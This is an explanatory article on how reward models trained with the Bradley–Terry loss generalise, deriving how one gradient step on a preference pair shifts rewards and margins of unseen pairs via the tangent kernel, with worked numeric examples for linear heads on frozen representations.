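# How a gradient step on one preference pair changes a reward model's predictions on unseen pairs

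## What is a reward model, and how is it trained on preference pairs?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers train reward models because people cannot read everything a language model writes. People compare a limited number of responses, developers train the reward model on those comparisons, and the reward model then scores new responses without further human help.

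The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In both uses, the reward model mostly scores responses that were not in its training comparisons, so its usefulness depends on how well it generalises.

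### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an exchange from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Suppose a labeler (a person paid to compare responses) prefers the warmer reply. That reply is then the chosen response $y^+$, the blunt one is the rejected response $y^-$, and the user's message is the prompt $x$.

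The pair does not record why the labeler chose the warm reply. That reply is kinder and longer, and its advice is more specific. Any of these differences could explain the choice, and each would imply something different about which reply the labeler would prefer in the next pair.

Preference labels are also noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two labelers who produced the training data agreed only about 73% of the time.

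### From text to a number

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide a language model into two parts. The backbone turns the sequence into a vector, the hidden representation $h$. An unembedding matrix then turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token.

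A reward model must give the whole response one score, which it can compute with a linear head. The head is a vector of weights $u$, with one weight for each entry of the hidden representation $h$. The reward is the inner product of $u$ and $h$, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the head uses $h$ at the end token. The backbone works from left to right, so $h$ reflects the full prompt and response only at that token.

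The head is much smaller than the backbone. The language model Llama-3.2-1B has roughly a billion parameters, but $h$ has 2,048 entries, so a linear head has 2,048 weights. Some developers use a larger head. For example, *OR Else* (2026) puts a network of about a million parameters on top of the same backbone and trains only the head.

As an invented example with two-entry vectors, suppose the head is $u = (1,\ 0.5)$ and the backbone produces $h = (-0.6,\ 2)$ for the warm reply and $h = (1.2,\ 0.4)$ for the blunt one. The warm reply gets a reward of $-0.6 + 1 = 0.4$ and the blunt reply gets $1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$, so the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

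### The Bradley–Terry loss

The margin of a pair is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one:

$$m = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-).$$

A positive margin means that the reward model ranks the pair correctly. In the example the margin is $0.4 - 1.4 = -1$.

Training needs a number that grows as the ranking gets worse, and the standard choice comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to estimate the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. Applied to responses, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is minus the (natural) logarithm of that probability:

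$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right).$$

How fast does the loss fall as the margin grows? Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = -\sigma(-m) = -g.$$

The error factor $g = \sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to a person preferring the rejected response.

| Margin $m$ | Probability of the correct preference $\sigma(m)$ | Loss $\ell$ | Error factor $g$ |
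|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

At a margin of −1, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss about six times as much as the same increase at a margin of 2. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model gets wrong and little to pairs that it already ranks correctly with confidence. This weighting seems to matter in practice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same weighting factor in the gradient of their own training loss, and when they removed it, the language model could degenerate.

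The exact values in the table depend on an assumption about how annotators judge responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one derivation of the sigmoid, which assumes that each response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, a slightly different curve replaces the sigmoid and the error factors change, but a larger margin still means a smaller loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defends the Bradley–Terry model because it yields a simple loss, but cautions against expecting it to capture every source of variation in preferences.

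### One gradient step

Training lowers the loss by changing the trainable weights a little at a time. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises when that weight increases slightly and all the others stay put. A gradient step moves every weight against its slope:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the trainable weights, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

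In the earlier two-entry example, with only the head trainable, raising the first weight by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the warm reply's reward by $0.6\varepsilon$ and raises the blunt reply's by $1.2\varepsilon$, so the margin shrinks by $1.8\varepsilon$. The loss changes by $-g$ times the change in the margin, with $g = 0.731$, so its slope with respect to the first weight is $0.731 \times 1.8 = 1.316$. Raising the second weight by $\varepsilon$ increases the margin by $(2 - 0.4)\varepsilon = 1.6\varepsilon$, so the slope with respect to that weight is $-0.731 \times 1.6 = -1.170$.

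With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the head from $(1,\ 0.5)$ to $(0.868,\ 0.617)$. The warm reply's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.713, and the blunt reply's falls from 1.4 to 1.289. The margin goes from −1 to −0.576 and the loss from 1.313 to 1.022. The reward model still wrongly scores the blunt reply higher, but by less. The error factor has dropped to 0.640, so the next step on this pair will be slightly smaller.

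A learning rate of 0.1 suits a toy example, but Razin and colleagues used one millionth to train whole reward models, including the backbone. They averaged the gradient over 32 pairs per step and used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's change according to that weight's recent gradients. In their theoretical analysis, they use the plain step above on a single pair.

### Ranking accuracy on unseen pairs

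A low loss on the training pairs is easy to reach and is weak evidence that a reward model will rank other pairs correctly. The more important measure is ranking accuracy on pairs not used in training, which is the share of those pairs with a positive margin. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, so a reward model that gives every response the same reward scores 0.5.

A reward model can rank its training pairs much more accurately than unseen pairs. In their chat experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the models ranked more than 99% of those pairs correctly. On 200 held-out pairs from the same dataset, the models with a linear head averaged about 75%. Some of this gap may come from the labels, since people also disagree about such pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models predicted the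 choices of the labelers who provided their training data 72.4% of the time, close to the rate at which those labelers agreed with one another. They predicted the choices of a held-out group of labelers 69.6% of the time.

Benchmarks define accuracy slightly differently, so their scores are hard to compare. *RewardBench* (2024) tests models on pairs of responses, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly requires models to pick the one correct response out of four, where guessing is right 25% of the time.

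Accuracy depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards in the presentation example leaves the margin at −1, the loss at 1.313, and the ranking wrong. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply the same preferences between responses to a prompt if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward of 1.4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. (OpenAI set the zero point of its InstructGPT reward model by shifting all rewards so that responses written by labelers averaged zero.) Similarly, a gradient step can flip the ranking of an unseen pair only if it changes the two rewards by different amounts.

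### Explicit and implicit reward models

A reward model with a linear head is an explicit reward model. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and the whole response, and the angle brackets denote the inner product.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model can also serve as a reward model with no head at all. A language model assigns a probability to any response, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. An implicit reward model compares that probability with the one from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before training:

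$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number that scales the reward. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value that Razin and colleagues used, a response whose probability has doubled since the start of training has a reward of $0.01 \times \log 2$, or about 0.007. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues produces a second term, which takes a great deal of computation to evaluate. This term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of every margin and can be left out of the formula.

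Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, yet they can differ considerably in how they rank unseen pairs.

### What a step does to everything else

The original Bradley–Terry setting has a separate free score for each competitor. Sun and colleagues give the modern example of a chatbot leaderboard, which scores 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons. In preference data for reward models, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so there are only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Separate scores would also provide no score for a new response. Reward models instead compute each score from features of the response, which the backbone supplies. If the score is a linear function of the features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression (the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no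 outcomes) on the difference between the two responses' features.

Because responses share features and a reward model scores them all with the same weights, a training step on one preference pair can also change the scores of all other responses. If each response had a separate score stored in a table, the step would change only the two scores for that pair.

Suppose another user is nervous about a driving test, and the backbone gives a reply to that user the hidden representation $(0.5,\ 1)$. Before the step on the presentation pair, the reply's reward was $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. With the new head, it is $0.434 + 0.617 = 1.051$, an increase of about 5%, even though nobody compared this reply with any other. The same step could have lowered the reward of a reply with a different hidden representation, or left it unchanged.

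After one small gradient step on one preference pair, the reward model's rewards for responses it was not trained on can also change. An inner product of two gradients determines these changes, which cannot be worked out from the training loss alone.

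## How does a step on one pair change the reward of another response?

In the driving-test example, one step on the presentation pair raised the reward of an unrelated reply from 1 to 1.051. That change was easy to calculate because the reward model had only two trainable weights and its reward was a linear function of them. A short derivation approximates the same kind of change for any reward model whose reward varies smoothly with its weights, even one with billions of weights.

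### Deriving the change

Call the pair in the training step A. Write $a^+$ for its prompt together with the chosen response, $a^-$ for its prompt together with the rejected response, and $b$ for any other prompt and response. Razin and colleagues define the change in the reward of $b$ as its reward after the step minus its reward before:

$$\Delta r(b) = r_{\theta - \eta \nabla \ell}(b) - r_\theta(b).$$

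For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new reward from the slopes at the old weights:

$$r_{\theta+\delta}(b) = r_\theta(b) + \langle \nabla r_\theta(b),\ \delta \rangle + O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

The gradient $\nabla r_\theta(b)$ contains the slopes of the reward of $b$, not of the loss, with respect to the weights. The last term is the remainder, which arises because these slopes change as the weights move. It shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving a small step cuts it to about a quarter.

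A training step sets $\delta = -\eta \nabla \ell$. Inserting this and subtracting the old reward from both sides gives

$$\Delta r(b) = -\eta\, \langle \nabla r(b),\ \nabla \ell \rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

The first term on the right is the first-order change. If similar weight changes would raise both the reward of $b$ and the loss on A, the inner product is positive and the step lowers the reward of $b$. When the inner product is negative, the step raises that reward.

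The loss depends on the weights only through the margin $m$ of pair A. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, which is $-g$, times the gradient of the margin:

$$\nabla \ell = -g\, \nabla m = -g\, \big(\nabla r(a^+) - \nabla r(a^-)\big).$$

Inserting this in the previous formula cancels the two minus signs:

$$\Delta r(b) = \eta\, g\, \langle \nabla r(b),\ \nabla r(a^+) - \nabla r(a^-) \rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

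The formula applies to both explicit and implicit reward models because the derivation does not depend on how the model computes its reward. It assumes a plain gradient step on a single pair. When developers average the gradient over a batch, the first-order change is the average of the changes each pair would produce alone. Adam rescales the change to each weight, so the inner product would need the same rescaling.

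### The tangent kernel

The inner product of the reward's gradients at two inputs is the tangent kernel:

$$k(b, a) = \langle \nabla r(b),\ \nabla r(a) \rangle.$$

With this notation, the first-order change is

$$\Delta r(b) \approx \eta\, g\, \big[k(b, a^+) - k(b, a^-)\big].$$

The learning rate and the error factor are both positive, so they affect only the size of the change. Its sign depends on whether $b$'s kernel value is larger with the chosen response or with the rejected one.

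In the driving-test example, only the head is trainable, so the gradient of each response's reward is that response's hidden representation. The driving-test reply, with representation $(0.5,\ 1)$, has a kernel value of $-0.3 + 2 = 1.7$ with the warm presentation reply and $0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$ with the blunt one. The difference of 0.7, multiplied by $\eta g = 0.1 \times 0.731$, gives a reward increase of 0.051. This matches the earlier calculation exactly because a linear reward has no remainder.

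A new response can closely resemble both responses in the training pair without its reward changing. For example, both presentation replies are in English and offer advice to a nervous person. To the extent that these shared features add the same amount to both kernel values, they cancel in the difference. The step changes the reward of $b$ only through the differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

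The current reward of a response is also a poor guide to how the step will change it. A third reply with the representation $(1,\ 0)$ has the same initial reward as the driving-test reply, 1, but the step lowers the third reply's reward to 0.868. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, which first appeared in 2019, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) compare inputs by their gradients instead of their outputs, because a neural network can give two inputs the same output for different reasons.

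For a network that uses each weight only once, they also write the kernel as a sum over activations, the intermediate numbers that neurons pass to one another. Each activation contributes the product of its values on the two inputs, multiplied by an importance weight. The importance weight is large and positive if, for both inputs, the output depends strongly and in the same direction on the neurons that use the activation. Two responses can therefore produce similar activations and still have a small kernel value if the reward depends on those activations for only one of them.

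A language model applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for each weight is a sum over the tokens, and the kernel multiplies these sums. Charpiat and colleagues conclude that two images can have similar gradients in a convolutional network (an image network that applies the same weights across the whole picture) without matching location by location. By the same reasoning, two responses can have similar gradients without matching token by token.

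### The change in an unseen pair's margin

Ranking accuracy depends on margins, so the more useful quantity is the change in the margin of an unseen pair. Call this pair B, with chosen response $b^+$ and rejected response $b^-$, and write $g_A$ for the error factor of pair A. Subtracting the change in one reward from the change in the other gives

$$\Delta m(B) = \Delta r(b^+) - \Delta r(b^-) \approx \eta\, g_A\, \langle \nabla m(B),\ \nabla m(A) \rangle.$$

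The inner product in this formula is the pair kernel $K(B, A)$. Each margin is a difference of two rewards, so multiplying out the inner product yields four tangent-kernel terms:

$$K(B, A) = k(b^+, a^+) - k(b^+, a^-) - k(b^-, a^+) + k(b^-, a^-).$$

The step therefore tends to improve the model's prediction on the unseen pair when its chosen response resembles the chosen response in A and its rejected response resembles the rejected one. Resemblance between one pair's chosen response and the other's rejected response tends to make the prediction worse.

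Suppose the driving-test reply is the chosen response in a pair, and the rejected response has the hidden representation $(0.9,\ 0.3)$. Before the step, their rewards are 1 and 1.05, so the margin is −0.05 and the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

| Responses compared | Tangent kernel | Contribution to the pair kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in B, chosen in A | 1.70 | +1.70 |
| Chosen in B, rejected in A | 1.00 | −1.00 |
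| Rejected in B, chosen in A | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Rejected in B, rejected in A | 1.20 | +1.20 |
| Total | | 1.84 |

The margin of the driving-test pair rises by $0.1 \times 0.731 \times 1.84 = 0.135$, to about 0.085. The reward model now ranks this pair correctly without having trained on it. It still misranks the presentation pair, whose margin rose by more but started much further below zero.

A step can do just as much harm. If the labeler had preferred the other driving-test reply, the pair kernel would have been −1.84, and the same step would have turned a correct ranking into a wrong one.

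### The change in the trained pair's own rewards

Setting B equal to A gives the change in the margin of the pair in the training step:

$$\Delta m(A) \approx \eta\, g_A\, \|\nabla m(A)\|^2.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order a step never lowers the margin of its own pair. In the presentation example, the squared length is $1.8^2 + 1.6^2 = 5.8$, which gives the increase of 0.424 found earlier.

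The first-order increase in the margin is zero only if the two responses have identical reward gradients. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, in a network with a linear last layer, two inputs with identical gradients also have identical outputs. An explicit reward model has such a layer, so the increase can be zero only when the model gives both responses the same reward. A small enough step must therefore raise the margin of any pair that the model misranks. A larger step may not, because the remainder may outweigh the first-order change.

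A rising margin does not mean that the chosen response gains reward and the rejected one loses it. The two rewards change by

$$\Delta r(a^+) \approx \eta\, g_A\, \big[k(a^+, a^+) - k(a^+, a^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta r(a^-) \approx \eta\, g_A\, \big[k(a^+, a^-) - k(a^-, a^-)\big].$$

In the presentation pair, the kernel value between the two replies is only 0.08, so the rewards move in opposite directions. If the chosen response instead has gradient $(2,\ 1)$ and the rejected one has gradient $(1,\ 0.2)$, the kernel value between them is 2.2, while the chosen response's value with itself is 5 and the rejected response's is 1.04. Both rewards then rise, the chosen one by $2.8\,\eta g_A$ and the rejected one by $1.16\,\eta g_A$. If the labels are swapped, both rewards fall, the chosen one by $1.16\,\eta g_A$ and the rejected one by $2.8\,\eta g_A$. The margin grows by $1.64\,\eta g_A$ with either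 labeling.

The rewards of the chosen and rejected responses rise or fall together when their gradients point in similar directions but have different lengths. Both rise if the kernel value between the two responses is larger than the rejected response's kernel value with itself, and both fall if it is larger than the chosen response's kernel value with itself.

In an explicit reward model, a fall in both rewards does not matter for the ranking, but in an implicit one it means the language model has become less likely to write the response people preferred.

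### The pair kernel is symmetric, but influence is not

Swapping the two pairs leaves the inner product unchanged, so $K(A, B) = K(B, A)$. But the effect of a step is also scaled by the error factor of the pair being trained on. A step on A changes the margin of B by $\eta\, g_A K(A, B)$, while a step on B changes the margin of A by $\eta\, g_B K(A, B)$.

With the original head, the presentation pair has an error factor of 0.731 and the driving-test pair has one of 0.512. A step on the presentation pair raises the driving-test margin by 0.135, while a step on the driving-test pair from the same starting weights raises the presentation margin by 0.094. The gap could be much wider if the reward model already ranked pair A correctly with a margin of 4. The error factor of A would then be about 0.018, so a step on A would barely change the margin of pair B, but a step on B could still change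 the margin of A considerably.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of forgetting in models that handle text and images, describes influence itself as symmetric, meaning that raising the likelihood of one example has the same marginal effect on a second example as the reverse. This is right to first order for log-likelihoods and ordinary fine-tuning, because the loss is minus the log-likelihood and its slope with respect to the log-likelihood is −1 for every example. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the reward margin is $-g$, which varies from pair to pair, so the influence between two pairs need not be symmetric.

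They use this symmetry to help explain why training on a model's own successful answers does less damage to its earlier knowledge. Symmetry alone cannot establish this, because two examples can also harm each other equally. Their comparisons of models trained on different data are better evidence.

We can also compare influence by fixing how far the trained example's output moves instead of fixing the learning rate, which is where Charpiat and colleagues start. For preference pairs, a step that raises the margin of A by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the margin of B by $\varepsilon\, K(A, B)/K(A, A)$. This removes the error factor but is still not symmetric, because the denominator depends on which pair is trained. For each unit of margin the trained pair gains, training on the presentation pair raises the driving-test pair's margin by $1.84/5.8 = 0.32$ units, while training on the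 driving-test pair raises the presentation pair's margin by $1.84/0.65 = 2.8$ units.

Dividing the kernel by the lengths of both gradients restores symmetry and gives a number between −1 and 1, which Charpiat and colleagues call the correlation. It is about 0.95 for these two pairs, so the gradients of their margins point in nearly the same direction. The difference between 0.32 and 2.8 comes from the gradients' different lengths.

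### When every response has its own reward

In the original Bradley–Terry setting, with its separate free scores, each reward depends on one weight that no other reward uses. The tangent kernel is 1 between a response and itself and 0 between any two different responses, so a step on pair A gives

$$\Delta r(a^+) = \eta\, g_A, \qquad \Delta r(a^-) = -\eta\, g_A, \qquad \Delta r(b) = 0 \text{ for every other response.}$$

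The margin of another pair changes only if it has a response in common with A.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, use this simplification to approximate the early training of a reward model. COPR is a method for updating a language model as human preferences change, and it needs a reward for each response in a ranked list. Suppose that people rank $J$ responses to a prompt from worst ($j = 1$) to best ($j = J$), and that all rewards start near zero. Every comparison then has an error factor of about one half. The response at rank $j$ wins $j - 1$ comparisons and loses $J - j$, so after one step on all the comparisons together its reward is

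$$r_j \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\big[(j - 1) - (J - j)\big] = \eta\left(j - \frac{J + 1}{2}\right).$$

With four responses and a learning rate of 0.1, the rewards are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Because these rewards are evenly spaced, the researchers replace the trained reward model with a formula that assigns evenly spaced scores by rank. They note that the even spacing fades as training continues, because the rewards grow and the sigmoid flattens. A second paper on the method, *COPR* (2024), therefore assumes only one pass through the preference data.

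Real reward models share weights between responses, but the rewards can still be evenly spaced. Suppose that every response in the list has the same kernel value $k_1$ with itself and the same value $k_2$ with each of the others. A comparison between two other responses then leaves $r_j$ unchanged, because its two kernel terms cancel. A comparison that involves response $j$ changes $r_j by $k_1 - k_2$ times the usual amount. The rewards therefore remain evenly spaced, but closer together or further apart. This approximation fails when some responses resemble each other more than others do, which seems likely in a real list that contains, for example, two near-copies and one refusal.

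At the opposite extreme, all responses have the same gradient. The chosen and rejected terms then cancel for every response, and the step changes no rewards, even for its own pair. For learning to carry over to new responses, the gradients must be similar enough for a step to change the new responses' rewards, but different enough for the step to separate good responses from bad ones.

### Where the idea came from

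Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to study how a whole network changes during training. Only the training inputs have labels, so the loss depends only on the network's outputs at those inputs. They showed that gradient descent also changes the outputs at other inputs, through the kernel. In continuous time, the output at an input $x$ changes at a rate of minus the average, over the training inputs $x_i$, of the kernel between $x$ and $x_i$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x_i$. The formula for reward models has the same structure, with two kernel terms for each pair because the loss compares two responses.

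Their best-known result concerns networks whose layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training. In a network of ordinary size, the kernel changes as the weights change, but the formula for a single step still applies because it uses only the gradients at the current weights. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, in their survey, also titled *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), call the kernel computed from these gradients the empirical neural tangent kernel. They point out that assuming it is constant is equivalent to assuming the model is linear in its weights.

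The survey mainly uses squared error, where the difference between the label and the prediction replaces the error factor. That difference can be arbitrarily large, but the error factor is always below 1, so a badly misranked pair has a bounded effect on the slope of the loss, however negative its margin becomes.

Charpiat and colleagues arrived at the same inner product while trying to explain how a network had become far more accurate than its training labels. They had trained it to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. The median error fell from 18 pixels in the original maps to 3.5 after training. They proposed that the errors average out over similar inputs, so they needed a measure of which inputs the network treats as similar. They measured how much a change in the weights that alters the output for one input also alters the output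 for another.

This measure leaves out the loss by design, whereas influence functions, an older statistical tool for tracing predictions to training data, include it. With noisy labels, the slopes of the loss late in training mostly reflect label errors that the network cannot fit, so a measure that includes them partly reflects noise. The formula for reward models keeps the tangent kernel separate from the loss. The kernel does not depend on the labels, which enter through the error factor and the choice of which response gets the plus sign.

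A full gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so these comparisons take a lot of computation. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) started from the similarity measure and looked for a smaller representation that needs only a forward pass, which runs the network without computing gradients.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) later applied the one-step analysis to fine-tuning language models. It splits the influence of one example on another into similarity, normalisation and a prediction gap. In a reward model, the tangent kernel corresponds to the similarity and the error factor to the gap. The normalisation factor drops out because the reward is a single number instead of a set of probabilities that must add up to 1.

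Razin and colleagues applied the approach to reward models to explain why explicit and implicit ones generalise differently. They started from the general formula and assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed during training, which let them write out the gradients for each kind of reward model.

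## What happens when only a linear head on frozen representations is trained?

When developers freeze the backbone of an explicit reward model, a training step can change only the linear head $u$, and the hidden representation of every response stays as pretraining left it. Developers can therefore run the backbone once over the dataset, store the vectors, and train the head on them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a design that works this way, although its head is a larger network that produces a range of possible rewards.

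When only the linear head is trained, the change in reward from a gradient step has a simple, exact formula. Training the backbone as well would add further terms.

### An exact formula for the change in reward

With only the head trainable, the gradient of each response's reward is its hidden representation, so a step on a training pair A gives the new head

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \eta\, g\,(h_{a^+} - h_{a^-}).$$

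To get the new reward of $b$, take the inner product of its unchanged representation with the new head. Subtracting the old reward leaves

$$\Delta r(b) = \langle u_{\text{new}}, h_b \rangle - \langle u, h_b \rangle = \eta\, g\, \langle h_b,\ h_{a^+} - h_{a^-} \rangle.$$

Razin and colleagues derive this result for explicit reward models. It has the same form as the general first-order formula, with hidden representations in place of gradients. It has no remainder term because the reward is linear in the head's weights, so its gradient with respect to them is constant. The formula is therefore exact for any learning rate.

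Margins become simpler too. Write $d_A = h_{a^+} - h_{a^-}$ for the difference vector of the training pair and $d_C$ for that of an unseen pair C. The four kernel terms then collapse into one inner product:

$$\Delta m(C) = \eta\, g\, \langle d_C, d_A \rangle.$$

This inner product does not depend on the head, so it stays constant during training. A linear head on frozen representations therefore has a constant kernel at any width, whereas Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler needed infinitely wide layers to get one.

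### A worked example

Suppose the head is $(0.5,\ 0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The chosen response in the training pair has the representation $(1,\ 2)$ and the rejected one has $(1,\ 0)$. Both rewards are 0.5, so the margin is 0 and the error factor is 0.5. The difference vector is $(0,\ 2)$, and the step moves the head by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0,\ 2) = (0,\ 0.1)$.

The table follows this pair and two unseen pairs, C and D, through three steps on the training pair.

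| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Margin at start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| C (unseen) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| D (unseen) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In pair C, the first step raises the chosen response's reward from 0.25 to 0.40 and the rejected response's from 0.50 to 0.55. The chosen response gains more because its second entry is larger, but the reward model still misranks the pair. Each later step is smaller because the error factor falls from 0.5 to 0.450 and then to 0.406 as the training margin grows. The margin of C turns positive at the third step.

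The reward model's prediction on pair D gets worse because D's rejected response has more of the second feature than its chosen response, and training on pair A increases the weight on that feature. The ranking of D is still correct after three steps, but if training continues on pair A alone, the twelfth step reverses it.

The first weight stays at 0.5 because the two training responses have the same first entry. Repeating the step moves the head's weights further along the same line. An unseen pair's margin never changes if its difference vector is perpendicular to that line, as with $(1,\ 1)$ chosen over $(0,\ 1)$.

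The formula is exact for rewards and margins but not for the loss, which is a curved function of the margin. After the first step, the loss on pair C falls by 0.055, from 0.826 to 0.771, close to the drop of 0.056 predicted from its initial slope. With a learning rate of 10, the formula still gives the correct new margin, 9.75, but the slope would predict a loss of about −4.8, which is impossible because the loss is always positive. The true loss would be about 0.00006.

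### What a linear head cannot separate

If two responses have the same hidden representation, any head gives them the same reward, so training the head on more preference data cannot make the reward model prefer one of them.

In practice, two different texts are very unlikely to have exactly the same representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard language models with random initial weights and ordinary gradient training give different texts different last-token representations with probability one. They also made about five billion comparisons among 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, the web and code repositories, and found no two equal representations in any model they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 0.62 apart.

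A more realistic problem is that two responses have nearly equal representations. The margin between them is at most the length of the head times the distance between their representations. If that distance is 0.62, a head of length 1 gives a margin of at most 0.62, and reaches it only if the head points exactly along the difference between the representations. Two answers to the same question that differ by one important "not" could be closer together than any two texts in that sample. The reward model could still learn to separate them, but it would need a long head or one that points in almost exactly the right direction.

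A linear head may be unable to fit the preferences even when the representations are well separated. Suppose the backbone gives a short, a medium and a long reply the representations $(1,\ 0)$, $(2,\ 0)$ and $(3,\ 0)$. The medium reply's reward is then always the average of the other two. Even if every labeler prefers the medium reply, no linear head can score it highest, but a head with a hidden layer could.

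Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe (a small model trained to read some property from hidden representations) fails, the cause is not missing information. This seems right, but a linear head can still fail when the information is present, because it can only use information that lies along a single direction.

### What all representations have in common

Suppose every representation contains the same vector $c$, so that $h_b = c + \tilde h_b$, where $\tilde h_b$ is the part specific to response $b$. The shared vector cancels in the training pair's difference vector, and the change in reward becomes

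$$\Delta r(b) = \eta\, g\, \langle c, d_A \rangle + \eta\, g\, \langle \tilde h_b, d_A \rangle.$$

The first term is the same for every response, so it shifts all rewards equally and doesn't change any margin.

For example, adding $(0,\ 10)$ to all six representations in the table leaves the initial rewards the same, because the second weight starts at zero. The first step still moves the head by $(0,\ 0.1)$, so every reward rises by an extra 1. The two responses in pair C get 1.40 and 1.55 instead of 0.40 and 0.55, and the margin is −0.15 either way. A developer who watched only the average reward would see a large change unrelated to ranking.

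Language models' representations seem to share a large component. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the cosine similarity between any two words is on average close to 1. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared the average representations of different tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, the centre of these averages is 379 units from the origin, and a typical token's average is only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, a newer Google model, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7.

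These measurements cover individual tokens, not whole responses. But an explicit reward model usually uses the representation at the end token, which is the same token for every response, so the shared component there may well be just as large.

The similarity between two responses is therefore a poor guide to what a training step will do. With a ratio of 0.3, two tokens whose specific parts are orthogonal would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Comparing two pairs' difference vectors, where the shared component cancels, better predicts how training on one pair affects the other.

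### Why the scale of a feature matters

Suppose the first entry of the representation measures how kind a reply is and the second measures how long it is. In a training pair, the chosen reply is kinder and longer, with difference vector $(1,\ 1)$. In an unseen pair, the chosen reply is kinder but shorter, with difference vector $(1,\ -0.5)$. The inner product of the two vectors is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which is positive, so a gradient step on the training pair increases the unseen pair's margin.

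Now suppose another backbone encodes the same information, but with length values twice as large. The difference vectors become $(1,\ 2)$ and $(1,\ -1)$, and their inner product is $1 - 2 = -1$. A gradient step on the same training pair now lowers the margin on the unseen pair.

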